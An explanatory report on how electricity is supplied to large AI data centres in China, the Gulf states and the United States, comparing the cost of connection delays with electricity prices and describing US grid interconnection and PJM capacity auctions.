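# State-planned and market-based electricity systems and the growth of AI computing in China, the Gulf states and the United States

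## What does a country need in order to power a large AI data centre?

An AI data centre is a building, or a group of buildings a few kilometres apart, full of computers that train and run artificial intelligence systems. The largest can draw as much electricity as a big city, and countries supply that electricity in different ways. In China, the state sets targets for power plants and lines, and state-owned companies build them. In the Gulf monarchies, above all Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, a state utility or a state purchasing company arranges the supply. In the United States, private investors, regulated utilities and several levels of government share decisions about supply.

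These arrangements affect how quickly a country can add frontier compute, the computing capacity for training and running the most capable AI models. They are also debated as part of the rivalry between the United States and China. In *What you need to know about AI energy use*, Ostrovsky (2026) notes that AI companies warn the United States could lose the AI race because of energy.

### Power and energy

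Power is the rate at which a site uses electricity, and energy is the total it uses over a period of time. Engineers measure a large site's power in megawatts (MW) or gigawatts (GW, 1,000 MW each), and its annual energy use in terawatt-hours (TWh). A site that draws 1 GW for all 8,760 hours of a year uses 8.76 TWh. Seattle uses about as much, roughly 9 TWh a year, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. Epoch AI is a research group that tracks the chips, buildings and electricity behind AI, and most public figures on the subject come from it.

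Data centres of every kind, including those that only store files and serve web pages, used 485 TWh of electricity in 2025, according to the International Energy Agency (IEA) in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. One gigawatt supplied continuously for a year is 8.76 TWh, so they used about 55 GW on average. The IEA expects them to use 950 TWh in 2030, which it elsewhere describes as slightly more than all the electricity Japan uses today. Consumption rose by 50% at AI-focused sites in 2025, compared with 17% for all data centres.

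A grid has to match supply to demand at every moment, so planners can't rely on yearly totals alone. A country can have plenty of energy over the year and still run short of power on a winter evening.

A gigawatt of solar panels produces a gigawatt only in strong sun. If the panels average a quarter of their rating over the year, they deliver about 2.2 TWh, a quarter of what a steady 1 GW site uses, and nothing at night. Four times as many panels would supply enough energy over the year, but still none at night. Batteries can move some of it into the evening, though Ostrovsky points out that current systems run down after a few hours. A training run needs high power day and night for weeks, so the site also needs gas, coal, hydropower, nuclear or a large grid that draws on all of them. National capacity figures add together the ratings of panels, turbines and reactors, so they overstate how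 much power a country could send to a data centre at night.

A data centre that runs on its own gas plant needs more generating capacity than it uses. Turbines break down and need maintenance, and the computers' demand can swing by more than half of their rated power within a second. The IEA calculates that such a site has to overbuild its generation by 30% to 70%, so a 1 GW site would need 1.3 to 1.7 GW of generators. A grid connection avoids most of this cost because thousands of customers share the same reserve plants.

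### How large the sites are

A data centre's size can be measured by its IT power, which is the electricity its computing equipment can draw, or by its facility power, which also includes cooling and electrical losses. Epoch AI's *Methodology* assumes that these additions raise peak power by 20% at the sites of the biggest cloud companies and by 40% elsewhere. Owners seldom publish either figure, so Epoch often uses satellite images to count the cooling units around a building, estimates how much heat they can remove and infers the IT power from that. About four in five of these estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026).

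Because AI chips differ in performance, computing capacity is usually measured in H100-equivalents (H100e). One H100e is the peak performance of one Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* calculates H100e by dividing a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's, then multiplying by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 has about 2.3 times the H100's peak, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100e. These figures are based on chip specifications, and performance on real workloads can be well below them.

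The five largest sites that Epoch AI lists are all in the United States. The last column divides computing capacity by IT power.

| Site | Owner | IT power (MW) | Computing capacity (H100e) | H100e per MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Memphis | SpaceXAI | 1,246 | 1,475,000 | 1,180 |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | 1,037 | 818,000 | 790 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle | 824 | 1,019,000 | 1,240 |
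| Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | 676 | 770,000 | 1,140 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 636 | 769,000 | 1,210 |

Amazon's New Carlisle site has a quarter more power than Abilene but a fifth less computing capacity. Amazon fills its sites with its own Trainium chips, which provide less computing capacity per megawatt by this measure. Electricity is therefore only a rough guide to computing capacity, even among American companies with unrestricted access to the best hardware.

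The sites are also growing fast. In August 2024 the largest was a Google site in Nebraska with 237 MW of IT power. Epoch AI finds that the record for IT power has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, and its *AI data centers* reports that the record for computing capacity has doubled every seven months. The largest project under construction, Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, should reach 2,263 MW in 2028.

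Epoch AI estimated that the AI chips sold worldwide by the end of 2025 needed about 30 GW, close to the peak demand of New York State. It multiplied the number of chips by their rated power, and then by 2.5 to allow for servers, networking and cooling. A second estimate starts from the 99 sites that Epoch AI now tracks, which have 15.7 GW of IT power and 20.4 GW of facility power. Epoch AI estimates that these sites had 46% of the world's AI computing capacity in early December 2026, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%. If the untracked chips need as much power per unit of computing capacity, the world total is now about 44 GW, and the interval gives a range of 26 to 68 GW. Both estimates are of capacity, and average consumption is typically 60% to 80% of that.

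According to Epoch AI's comparison, 30 GW equals about 5% of average generation in the United States and 2.5% in China, but 25% in Japan, 50% in France and 90% in the United Kingdom. A country with a smaller grid can still host one or two giant sites, but few countries could host a large share of the world's frontier compute without greatly expanding their power systems.

### From empty land to running chips

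Stargate Abilene, which the developer Crusoe is building in Texas for Oracle and OpenAI, is an example of a site of roughly a gigawatt. It covers 875 acres, had about 3,000 workers in July 2025 and will cost an estimated $32 billion. Crusoe planned to reach 1.2 GW two years after starting construction.

A developer begins with land and permits. The land must be large, fairly flat and close to a strong power line or gas pipeline, preferably both. Distance from users hardly matters, since a language model takes far longer to write an answer than the answer takes to cross an ocean. In the United States, the usual permits cover air quality, water and building work. Even a site with a full grid connection needs an air permit for its diesel backup generators. Under the US Clean Air Act, a facility that emits more than 100 tons of pollutants a year faces much stricter requirements, and a gigawatt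 of diesel generators could pass that limit within hours, so diesel remains a backup.

The next step is a grid study, the first stage of interconnection, which is the process of connecting a power plant or a large user to the grid. Engineers at the utility or grid operator simulate the network with the new load on it. They check whether any line would overheat, whether the voltage would hold if a large power plant failed, and what new equipment would fix any problems. Developers tend to request more power than they will use at first, because they fill their data halls gradually, and these larger requests make the studies harder.

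The data centre then needs a supply of power. If existing plants have spare capacity, this step takes no time. Otherwise, the quickest large source is usually a gas plant, but gas turbines have become scarce, with orders up 70% in 2025. The trade publication NS Energy, summarising earlier IEA findings, reported waits of several years for turbines, long enough to delay some new plants until after 2030.

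Power lines and transformers can take longer to obtain than anything else on the site. A transformer converts the voltage of the long-distance line to the level local equipment needs, and the largest ones are made to order. In an industry survey for the IEA's *Rising component prices and supply chain pressures are hindering the development of transmission grid infrastructure*, buyers waited two to three years for cables and up to four years for large transformers, twice as long as in 2021. A new transmission line takes four to eight years in advanced economies, according to NS Energy's summary, and the IEA names permitting as the main cause of delay.

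The buildings go up faster. Epoch AI assumes it takes about 150 days from a finished roof to first operation, to install the wiring, cooling and racks that hold the chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) reports times of 1 to 3.6 years from the start of construction to 1 GW of facility power. The shortest is a projection by the company xAI for Colossus 2.

The last requirement, and the most expensive, is chips. Epoch AI estimates that a data centre costs $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, of which $26 billion goes on servers and networking. Chip supply is also tight. The IEA expects a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, a component of AI chips, to last until at least the end of 2027. Because the hardware is so expensive, an operator can lose far more money by waiting a year for electricity than by paying a high price for it.

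Many of these steps can happen at the same time. A developer can apply for permits and a grid study while still negotiating for the land. It can also order transformers and turbines before the approvals arrive, though it may end up with no use for them. Builders can put up the halls while the utility builds the line. Abilene started on its own gas turbines and was to connect to the grid later. It also opened in stages, with 105 MW of IT power in September 2025, 211 MW that December and 824 MW a year later. Some steps have a fixed order, though. The utility cannot settle what to build until the study is done, and the racks cannot go in until the cooling works.

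The slowest chain of steps therefore sets the opening date. If the halls need eighteen months, the chips twelve and the transformer four years, finishing the halls six months early won't make the site open any sooner. Finding a used transformer, or running on gas turbines in the meantime, could bring the opening forward by years. Developers worry most about the time from choosing a site to having enough electricity there to run the data centre, which they call "time to power".

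Economists call the input in shortest supply the binding constraint, and the idea applies to whole countries as well as single sites. A country with spare electricity for 10 GW of data centres but chips for only 3 GW can run 3 GW, and building more power plants would not raise that figure. If it then bought enough chips for 12 GW, electricity would become the constraint and limit it to 10 GW. China is currently short mainly of chips, while American developers complain most about power and grid connections. The IEA describes a worldwide scramble for electricity, grid connections, manufacturing capacity, chips and capital all at once, so easing one shortage may only expose another.

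### Two ways of deciding what to build

Power plants and lines last for decades, and someone has to commit money to them before demand is certain. Demand from data centres is extremely uncertain. In *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026), Uptime Institute expects developers to complete half of the proposed sites above 100 MW, and only about a quarter of all the planned power to be actively used. Building for every proposal would therefore leave a country with about four times the capacity it needed, while waiting for certainty would also delay power for serious customers.

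In a planned system, the state sets targets for power plants and lines and directs companies it owns to build them. In a market-allocated system, what is built and who is served depend largely on prices, contracts and private investment, all subject to regulation. The two systems differ in who forecasts demand, who decides what to build, who pays if the forecast is wrong, and who can reject a project.

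| | China | Gulf states | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who forecasts demand? | National and provincial planners, with the state grid companies | The state utility or state power buyer | Utilities and regional grid operators, largely from developers' requests |
| Who decides what to build? | Planners set targets and approve projects; mostly state-owned companies build | The government and its power buyer, which put plants out to tender | Private investors in some regions; utilities with state regulators' approval in others |
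| Who pays if the forecast is wrong? | State-owned companies, and customers through tariffs | The state buyer, under long contracts, and so the treasury or customers | Investors, utility customers or the data centre, depending on local rules |
| Who can say no? | Central and provincial authorities | The government and its utility | Regulators, grid operators, local governments, landowners and courts |

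The pace of each system depends largely on who bears the loss if a new plant stands idle. State companies in China can build ahead of demand because no private lender will force them into bankruptcy if a plant stands half idle, and the public bears the loss. American investors usually want a customer to sign a contract before they build, which protects them from idle plants but makes the customer wait for power.

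In the United States, the answer also varies by region. Some regions run a capacity market, an auction that pays power plants in advance to be available in a later year. *Five Concerns About AI Data Centers, and What to Do About Them* (2026), from the Washington technology policy institute ITIF, explains that households in those regions can pay for a forecast of AI demand before anyone has built the data centre. The same forecast has no such immediate effect in regions that pay generators only for the electricity they deliver.

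None of the three has a purely state-planned or market-based system. Chinese factories and data centres buy much of their electricity through contracts and provincial power markets, at prices that move with supply and demand, although planners still steer what gets built. Gulf governments leave much of the construction and part of the ownership to private companies. The state buyer announces a plant of a certain size, developers bid, and the winner sells the output to the state at an agreed price for decades. In much of the United States, especially the Southeast, utilities face little competition to supply data centres because each has a legal monopoly over its area, and a state commission approves its investments and prices. Memphis, where Colossus 2 stands, gets its grid electricity from the Tennessee Valley Authority, which the federal government owns.

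## How much is a year of delay worth compared with cheaper electricity?

A government that wants AI data centres can offer developers cheap electricity, early access to it, or both. Developers of frontier compute usually care much more about getting electricity early than getting it cheaply, because it is a small part of the cost of computing and a site without power earns nothing.

### Electricity's share of the cost

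Epoch AI's model puts the yearly cost of a typical American site with 1 GW of IT power at $8.5 million per megawatt, with the price of the chips and buildings spread over their working lives. The model assumes grid electricity at 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour (kWh), computers that draw 71% of their rated power on average, and another 14% for cooling and electrical losses. Each megawatt of IT power then uses about 7,100 MWh a year, which costs $590,000, or 7% of the total.

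Some papers give a far higher share. *Solver-Free and Cost-Aware Online Scheduling of AI Data Center Tasks* (2026) puts electricity at about two-thirds of an AI data centre's operating cost. The figures don't conflict, because operating cost leaves out the chips and the buildings. A company deciding where to build still has to pay for both, unlike one running a finished site.

An idle chip costs its owner the rent it could have earned. Epoch AI's *What does the war in Iran mean for AI?* (2026) cites an estimate that an H100 in the United States uses about $1,000 of electricity a year, and notes that it rents for more than $15,000 a year. Halving the price of electricity would save the owner about $500 a year, roughly the rent lost in twelve days without power. Even a delay within a single day can cost more than the cheaper electricity saves. In the simulations of *Optimal Scheduling of Multi-Site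 AI Data Centers in Day-Ahead Markets* (2026), operators can postpone training until electricity gets cheaper later in the day, but they never do so when an hour of a chip's time is worth $2.

### What a year of delay costs

In June 2026 the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank in Washington, published *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), which estimates the cost of waiting. It uses a financial model of a hypothetical 100 MW data centre, run for ten countries. In the model, the site runs Nvidia's GB200 chips, which rent for $10 an hour at first, are busy 70% of the time and are replaced every four years. The site operates for twelve years and is then valued at eight times its average yearly earnings. The model discounts future money at 6% a year after inflation, roughly what big technology companies pay for capital. The results are averages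 of two cases, one in which the site waits for a grid connection and one in which it starts earlier on small gas turbines or engines.

On these assumptions, the American site is worth about $10 billion over its life. The table shows how much various changes would reduce that value.

| Change | Loss ($ million) |
|---|---|
| 18-month delay | 877 |
| One-year delay | 543 |
| Electricity price doubles | 441 |
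| Six-month delay | 353 |
| State tax incentives end | 338 |
| Electricity price rises by half | 221 |
| Three-month delay | 178 |
| 20% tariff on servers, with buyers bearing 60% of it | 172 |
| Immediate federal tax write-off for equipment ends | 61 |
| 5% tariff on servers, with buyers bearing 60% of it | 43 |

A year's delay costs a developer more than paying double for electricity over the whole life of the site. By the same calculation, free electricity would be worth $441 million to the developer, which is less than the value of opening a year sooner. A state utility can therefore offer more by connecting a site a year early than by supplying cheap electricity.

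Most of the loss from delay comes from receiving money later. At a 6% discount rate, postponing an entire $10 billion project by a year reduces its value today to $9.43 billion. That loss of $570 million is close to the model's $543 million. Phillips-Robins and colleagues thus treat the revenue as postponed rather than lost. They add that a company training its own models could also fall behind its rivals, but the discounting doesn't account for that. Their model also works in whole years, which makes its results uneven, so a full year of delay costs less than twice as much as six months.

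Project completion times differ between countries by far more than a few months. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a typical project takes 22 months from approval to first operation in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), 24 in the United States, 34 in the United Kingdom, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany. They rank the UAE first by value, the United States second and Germany last. If American projects took a year longer, the United States would fall to fifth, behind the UAE, Finland, Canada and India. If they took nine months less, it would rise to first. India would rise from fifth to second if its projects took a year less. The UAE would fall to fourth if the war with Iran delayed its projects by eighteen months.

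The ranking of countries is less certain than the cost of delay. The UAE's 22-month figure is based largely on one unfinished project, Stargate UAE, and Phillips-Robins and colleagues report only low to moderate confidence in their timelines outside the United States. They also value the UAE site 3.5% above the American one, but a two-month lead is worth only about 1% at the model's own prices, so something else, perhaps taxes, must explain most of the gap. The ten countries include neither China nor Saudi Arabia, so the ranking can't be used to compare China's planned system with the others.

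### Ten years of doubled bills

A simple calculation gives a similar answer. A site that draws 100 MW all year uses 876 gigawatt-hours (GWh). At 7 cents per kWh, the bill is about $61 million. If the price doubles, the developer pays an extra $61 million every year.

Later payments are worth less today, so we discount the extra bills at 6% a year. The payment due after one year is then worth $58 million today, and the one due after ten years is worth $34 million. All ten together are worth about $450 million.

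The cost of a year's delay depends on whether the developer loses a year's revenue for good or the whole project moves back a year. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a new 100 MW site at full capacity earns nearly $200 million a month, or about $2.4 billion a year. If that revenue never comes back, the delay costs more than five times as much as doubling the site's electricity bills for ten years. This comparison overstates the loss for a developer that hasn't yet bought its chips, since it still has the money for them. If the whole project moves back a year, the loss is the $543 million in the table, which is still more than the extra electricity bills.

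A delay costs more if the chips have already arrived. At Epoch AI's price of $26 billion per gigawatt for servers and networking, a site with 100 MW of IT power needs $2.6 billion of equipment. If that equipment has a four-year life, it loses about $650 million in value for each year it sits in a warehouse.

*The economics behind data center growth* (2025), by the economic consultancy CRA, puts a lower value on speed. It calculates that a big cloud company would pay almost 25% more for energy to open a data centre one year sooner, while the Carnegie model supports paying at least double. CRA assumes that a data centre costs $12 million per megawatt to build, less than a third of Epoch AI's $38 million. That probably explains much of the difference, because less money is at stake when a cheaper site is delayed.

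### Adding the wait to the price of electricity

Developers also have to choose between power sources that become available at different times. *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues, 2026) compares four ways of powering a site in the continental United States.

| Power supply | Time until it works |
|---|---|
| Off-grid solar and batteries, alternating current (AC) | 2 years |
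| Off-grid solar and batteries, direct current (DC) | 2 years |
| Off-grid gas turbines with diesel backup | About 4 years |
| Grid connection | 2.5 to 5 years, depending on the state |

Solar panels, batteries and chips all work on direct current (DC), while the grid carries alternating current (AC). An all-DC site avoids converting the electricity back and forth, which saves equipment and energy. Newkirk and colleagues find that an all-DC site costs 18% less on average than the AC version.

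The usual way to compare power plants is the levelised cost of energy: the discounted cost of building and running the plant, divided by the discounted energy it delivers. Newkirk and colleagues add the value of the computing that the developer forgoes while it waits:

$$\text{speed-adjusted cost}=\frac{\sum_t \dfrac{C_t+L_t}{(1+r)^{t+0.5}}}{\sum_t \dfrac{E_t}{(1+r)^{t+0.5}}}$$

Here *C* is the cost of building and running the power supply in year *t*, *E* is the energy it delivers that year, and *r* is the discount rate, 7%. The extra half year in the exponent places each year's costs at its midpoint. *L*, the value of lost computing, is the number of chips times the hours each could have run before the power arrives times the hourly rent, which is $2.40 for an H100.

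West Texas is an example of how the formula works. DC solar with batteries costs 27 cents per kWh there, compared with a grid price of 5.5 cents in the model. A site with 100,000 H100s would use roughly 0.9 TWh a year, so solar would cost about $190 million a year more. Over 25 years, discounted at 7%, that adds up to a little over $2 billion. But solar takes two years to build and a grid connection takes three, so the solar site could rent out its chips for an extra year, for $2.1 billion. That would roughly offset the extra cost of electricity. Where a grid connection takes five years, solar would allow three extra years of rent, worth about $6 billion, and could be the better choice even at a much higher price per kWh.

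Newkirk and colleagues repeat the full calculation for 4,317 locations. If they leave out the value of lost computing, the grid is usually cheapest. Once they include it, DC solar is cheapest in 85% of locations and the grid in 15%. If gas plants arrive in three years instead of four, DC solar is cheapest in 55%, gas in 35% and the grid in 9%.

The formula counts the full rent for every idle hour and leaves out any benefit to the developer from buying its chips later, so it makes waiting look more expensive than the Carnegie model does. Solar's advantage also depends on gas plants being slow to open. Turbine waiting lists are long, but Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that an American site can open in 18 months on small turbines or engines, which would be six months sooner than with solar.

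Land is another obstacle. In one design by Newkirk and colleagues, a 65 MW site in southern California needs 447 MW of solar panels. A 1 GW site built the same way would need about 28,500 acres for its panels, more than thirty times the area of Stargate Abilene. The 85% is a share of equal map areas, regardless of whether a developer could buy that much land in each one. The study also estimates how long data centres wait for a grid connection from the waiting times of new power plants, because systematic data on large users don't exist. The case for getting power sooner is therefore stronger than the case for using solar to do it.

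### When cheap power would matter more

All these results depend on what an hour of computing is worth. Newkirk and colleagues find that in their median location, a developer would be indifferent between DC solar and waiting for the grid if an H100 rented for $1.61 an hour. *GPU Cloud Prices Collapse* (Crosley 2025) reports that an index of H100 rents fell from $3.06 in September 2024 to $2.36 in June 2025. One-year rentals were closer to the break-even price that October, at $1.70 an hour, according to *Nvidia H100 Prices Surge as AI Demand Outpaces Supply* (The Technology Express). At $1.70, waiting for the grid would have been the better choice in nearly half of locations.

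Rents then recovered to $2.35 by March 2026, a rise that SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* attributes to a surge in demand for AI models. By mid-October, EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reported transactions above the $2.40 that Newkirk and colleagues assume. The Carnegie model's $10 an hour also looks about right, because Nvidia's B200, from the same generation as the GB200, rented for $9.52 in late November, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026).

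The Carnegie results also give a rough estimate of how far revenue would have to fall for a year's delay to cost no more than a doubling of electricity prices. A year's delay costs about 5.4% of the site's value, so the two costs would be equal if that value fell from $10 billion to $8.1 billion. In the model, a 5% change in revenue changes the value by about 8.5%, so this would take a lasting fall in revenue of about 11%, beyond the decline the model already includes as chips age. Rents rose by nearly 40% in the five months to March 2026, so an 11% fall is plausible. If demand collapsed, a delay might save money, because the developer could cancel its chip orders.

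How long the chips last makes less difference. Epoch AI finds that a 1 GW site would cost about $13 billion a year if its chips lasted three years and $7 billion if they lasted seven. Electricity would be less than 5% of that cost with three-year chips and about 8% with seven-year chips. Longer-lived chips would also lose less of their value during a year of delay.

Large price differences between countries can outweigh speed even now. British industry pays about three times the American price for electricity, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues. If paying double the American price adds $441 million, paying triple adds about $880 million, the same as the cost of an 18-month delay. Cheap power is worth much less to a country whose rivals' prices are only slightly higher.

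Electricity prices would matter more in every country if profit margins were thin. Suppose a cloud company earns $100 and spends $93, including $7 on electricity. Doubling the price of electricity would wipe out its profit, even though electricity is a small part of its costs. Epoch AI suggests that a rise of 10% to 20% in total costs could be enough to stop some planned projects. If electricity makes up 7% of total costs, its price would have to rise by more than 140% to raise the total by 10%.

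Cheap power would help most at older sites that do inference, which means running finished models for users. A 100 MW site spends about $5 million a month on electricity at 7 cents per kWh. That is 2.5% of its revenue when the chips are new and earn $200 million a month. Phillips-Robins and colleagues expect that monthly revenue could fall to tens of millions before the owner replaces the chips. At $30 million a month, electricity would be 17% of revenue, and an owner who planned to keep the old chips running for years would have good reason to choose a place with cheap power, even if it took longer to connect.

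## How does the United States decide who gets power, and why can it take years?

In the United States, several parties share the decision over whether a data centre gets a gigawatt of electricity. The local utility handles the request, state regulators approve the terms, a regional operator manages the wider grid, and in many regions private investors decide whether to build more power plants. A new user has to wait for the slowest of them. Delays are expensive for developers, so federal and state governments have been trying since 2025 to shorten the wait.

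### From request to contract

The best-documented cases come from PJM, the largest American grid region, which covers all or part of 13 states from New Jersey to Illinois. It includes northern Virginia, which has the world's largest cluster of data centres. An organisation called PJM Interconnection runs the grid, but local utilities own the lines.

A developer therefore starts by applying to the utility that owns the nearest high-voltage lines, stating where the site is, how much power it will need and when. Each utility has its own procedure, according to FERC's *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026). FERC, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, regulates interstate transmission and wholesale power markets.

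The utility then carries out the grid study. PJM's rules contain no study procedure for large users, and FERC provisionally found that this gap makes the rules unjust. FERC wants these studies finished within 60 to 90 days of a request.

The study shows which network upgrades the grid needs, meaning new lines, substations and transformers beyond the short connection to the site. In PJM, the utility usually plans these upgrades as local projects, and PJM Interconnection checks only that they do not harm the rest of the grid. If several large users together overload the main regional lines, PJM Interconnection plans a regional project instead.

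All customers in a utility's zone share the cost of a local grid project. For the largest regional projects, PJM Interconnection divides half the cost among zones in proportion to their peak demand and the other half according to how much each zone uses the new line. Other customers therefore pay part of the cost of upgrades for a data centre, and they keep paying if it closes early or never opens.

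Buckeye, a wholesale electricity buyer in PJM, told FERC that about 10 GW of demand growth in Virginia, mostly from data centres, had led to about $12 billion of transmission investment, or about $1.2 billion per gigawatt. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt of data centre capacity costs $38 billion, so the transmission investment is equal to about 3% of that. Most developers could afford to pay for the transmission, but households would notice the cost on their bills.

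The last step is the contract. State regulators approve its price and conditions, and utilities increasingly ask large users for deposits and minimum payments. Sidley's *FERC Charts a New Path for Large Load Co-Location in PJM* (2026) explains that states also decide how much of the transmission bill each retail customer pays. Identical data centres on either side of a state border can therefore get quite different terms.

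The study and the contract can take months, but most of the wait is for construction. A site that needs a new transmission line or a large transformer can wait years longer than one beside a strong substation with spare capacity.

### The queue for power plants

The five-year wait to connect to the American grid that news reports often mention is for power plants. Osmonbekov (2026), in *AI wants electricity now. The electric grid needs years to catch up*, cites research from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory that plants completed in 2025 took a median of five years from requesting a connection to starting commercial operation. The median wait for a connection rose from under 20 months in 2005 to 55 months in 2023, according to Gillett (2026) in *What's really slowing down the AI buildout*.

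A data centre doesn't normally join this queue. In PJM, a utility that already uses the regional grid can simply notify PJM Interconnection that it has a new customer to serve. There are no comparable national figures for how long large users wait.

The plant queue still affects data centres, because new users need new plants. PJM Interconnection used to study proposed plants one at a time in order of application. It now studies them in groups and expects to process new applications in one to two years. PJM's *2027/2028 Base Residual Auction Reserve Target Shortfall Report* (2026) argues that the queue is no longer the main obstacle. About 57 GW of projects have completed their studies and signed or received connection agreements, yet many are stalled for other reasons. Since 2020, developers have ended signed agreements for another 24 GW, including 13.5 GW of gas plants.

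PJM Interconnection has an interest in defending its process. The old queue also contributed to today's shortage, since most plants that could open by June 2027 had to apply between 2015 and 2021. But if 57 GW of projects already have permission to connect, faster studies alone won't bring many plants online in the next few years.

### Who holds authority

| Body | What it decides |
|---|---|
| Local utility | Studies the request, plans local upgrades and builds the connection |
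| State utility commission | Retail prices and contracts, who may sell electricity to end users, and usually the routes of new lines |
| Regional grid operator | Daily operation of the grid, regional line plans, the plant queue and the wholesale markets |
| FERC | Whether interstate transmission charges and wholesale market rules are fair |
| Local government | Land use and building permits |

The Federal Power Act gives FERC authority over interstate transmission and wholesale sales, while the states control retail sales and what gets built. A large data centre falls under both federal and state authority. FERC claims exclusive authority over how operators and utilities study a large user's effect on the interstate grid, but leaves the states to regulate the project's siting and the sale of electricity to that user.

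This division matters less in the Southeast and much of the West, where there is no regional operator and one monopoly utility handles all of these roles. The utility can tell a developer fairly quickly what it is willing to build, but if it refuses, the developer has no other utility to ask.

### Lines that cross state borders

A company building an interstate gas pipeline needs one main approval, from FERC, which also allows it to take land from unwilling owners at a fair price, but a power line needs approval from each state it crosses. State regulators ask whether the line will benefit their own residents, and a state in the middle may get the towers but little of the electricity. Lines over federal land also need federal permits. The developers of SunZia, a line that carries wind power from New Mexico to Arizona, began seeking permits in 2006 and started construction in 2023.

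In 2005, Congress gave FERC limited authority to approve transmission lines in certain areas when states refuse, and it strengthened that authority in 2021. No developer had built a line under that authority by the end of 2025.

Deciding who pays for a new line is just as contentious. A line changes how electricity flows across a whole region, so people in every zone can argue that someone else benefits more. Ohio customers, for example, can end up paying for lines needed because of Virginia's data centres. Utilities can avoid most of this argument by building inside their own zones, where regional review is light and projects are easier to approve, but these projects can't bring in spare power from a distant region.

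### Requests for data centres that may never open

A developer needing one site may ask several utilities for power and build wherever it gets the best answer. Each utility sees only its own request, so if all of them add the project to their forecasts, the combined total includes the same data centre several times. Other requests come from landowners who have no tenant or chips and hope to sell a site with power.

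These requests make it hard to know what to build. PJM Interconnection's 2025 forecast showed peak demand rising by 32 GW between 2024 and 2030, 30 GW of it from data centres. Chicago's utility, ComEd, submitted an expected increase of 11 GW by 2040, 6 GW more than it had submitted a year earlier.

Speculative requests also delay serious ones. If a utility reserves capacity on a line for a project that never opens, the next applicant may have to wait for an unnecessary upgrade. When the speculative project withdraws, the utility has to redo its studies.

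Fees discourage speculative requests only if they are large. The Southwest Power Pool (SPP), which runs the grid in the central plains, charges a large user a $10,000 application fee and a study deposit of $100,000, or $300,000 if the user needs a more detailed study. FERC expects these deposits to discourage speculation, but even the larger one is less than 0.001% of the cost of a gigawatt site. A minimum payment is a much stronger deterrent. In 2025 Ohio let the utility AEP Ohio charge new data centres for at least 85% of the capacity they reserve, for up to twelve years, and requests there fell from 30 GW to 13 GW.

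PJM Interconnection has begun checking for duplicate requests, and in January 2026 it reduced its forecast for 2030 by 0.9 GW. The federal Energy Department wants it to also track which projects open, shrink or disappear, as Howland (2026) reports in *DOE presses PJM on ratepayer protections from large load costs*.

### PJM's capacity auctions

In its capacity market, PJM Interconnection forecasts peak demand, adds a reserve, and buys capacity, starting with the cheapest offers. Nearly all the plants it selects get the same price, including those built decades ago. It counts only the part of a plant's rated capacity that it expects to be available when the grid is under the most strain.

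The table uses figures from PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026). The reserve margin is the amount by which capacity exceeds forecast peak demand.

| Year of delivery | Results published | Price ($ per MW per day) | Total payments ($ billion) | Target reserve margin | Reserve margin obtained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024/25 | February 2023 | 28.92 | 2.2 | 17.7% | 20.4% |
| 2025/26 | July 2024 | 269.92 | 14.7 | 17.8% | 18.5% |
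| 2026/27 | July 2025 | 329.17 | 16.1 | 18.6% | 18.9% |
| 2027/28 | December 2025 | 333.44 | 16.4 | 20.0% | 14.9% |
| 2028/29 | July 2026 | 325.00 | 16.4 | 20.0% | 14.7% |

The price rose more than ninefold in the July 2024 auction, yet the two most recent auctions still fell 6.5 GW and 6.8 GW short of PJM Interconnection's capacity target. The target is meant to limit blackouts to about one day in ten years, so a shortfall raises the risk of blackouts but doesn't make them certain. The shortfalls are also small compared with the uncertainty about demand. If a quarter of the 30 GW of data-centre growth that PJM forecasts by 2030 didn't happen, the 7.5 GW error would be larger than either shortfall.

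High prices have brought very little new supply so far. In the latest auction, new plants and additions to existing ones provided only 525 MW, which will earn about $62 million of the $16.4 billion. The rest goes to other suppliers, mostly existing plants. Some old plants would close without that money, but customers are paying far more for almost the same set of plants.

Much of the delay arises because new power plants take longer to develop than data centres. A large data centre can be ready in 12 to 18 months, while PJM Interconnection estimates that a new gas plant takes 44 months, up from 24 in the past. An investor who reacted at once to the July 2024 auction price would therefore finish a plant around March 2028, even without permit or connection problems. PJM used to hold its auctions more than three years before the delivery year, but it held the latest one only 23 months before,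 leaving less time to build.

The region also had less spare capacity than before. Owners closed about 54 GW of plants between 2011 and 2023, while demand was flat and new gas plants were cheap. Local opposition then slowed the replacements. Permitting accounts for 29% of the changes developers have made to construction schedules since 2023.

Investors also have little certainty about future income. A large gas plant can cost $2.5 billion and run for decades, but each auction sets the price for a single year. An owner who builds because the price is $325 could see it fall back to $29 a few years later if the data centres don't come. Frequent changes to the auction rules add to the risk.

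The most disputed cause is the price cap. PJM Interconnection agreed with the governors of its 13 states and FERC on a maximum and minimum price for four auctions, the American Public Power Association reports. The maximum was $325 in the latest auction. PJM calculates that without these limits the price would have been about $555 in most of the region, and total payments would have been $13.3 billion higher for only 77 MW more capacity.

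The calculation seems to support the cap strongly, but it uses the offers that owners made under the cap. Higher prices might have attracted other offers and, over several years, persuaded more investors to build. PJM argues that a cap set below the cost of new plants discourages investment and can encourage existing plants to sell to neighbouring regions. Utility Dive, a trade publication, quotes one market observer who fears "an intervention doom loop", with each intervention leading to another. The cap has probably saved customers a great deal in the short run without reducing capacity much, but it could do more harm the longer it lasts.

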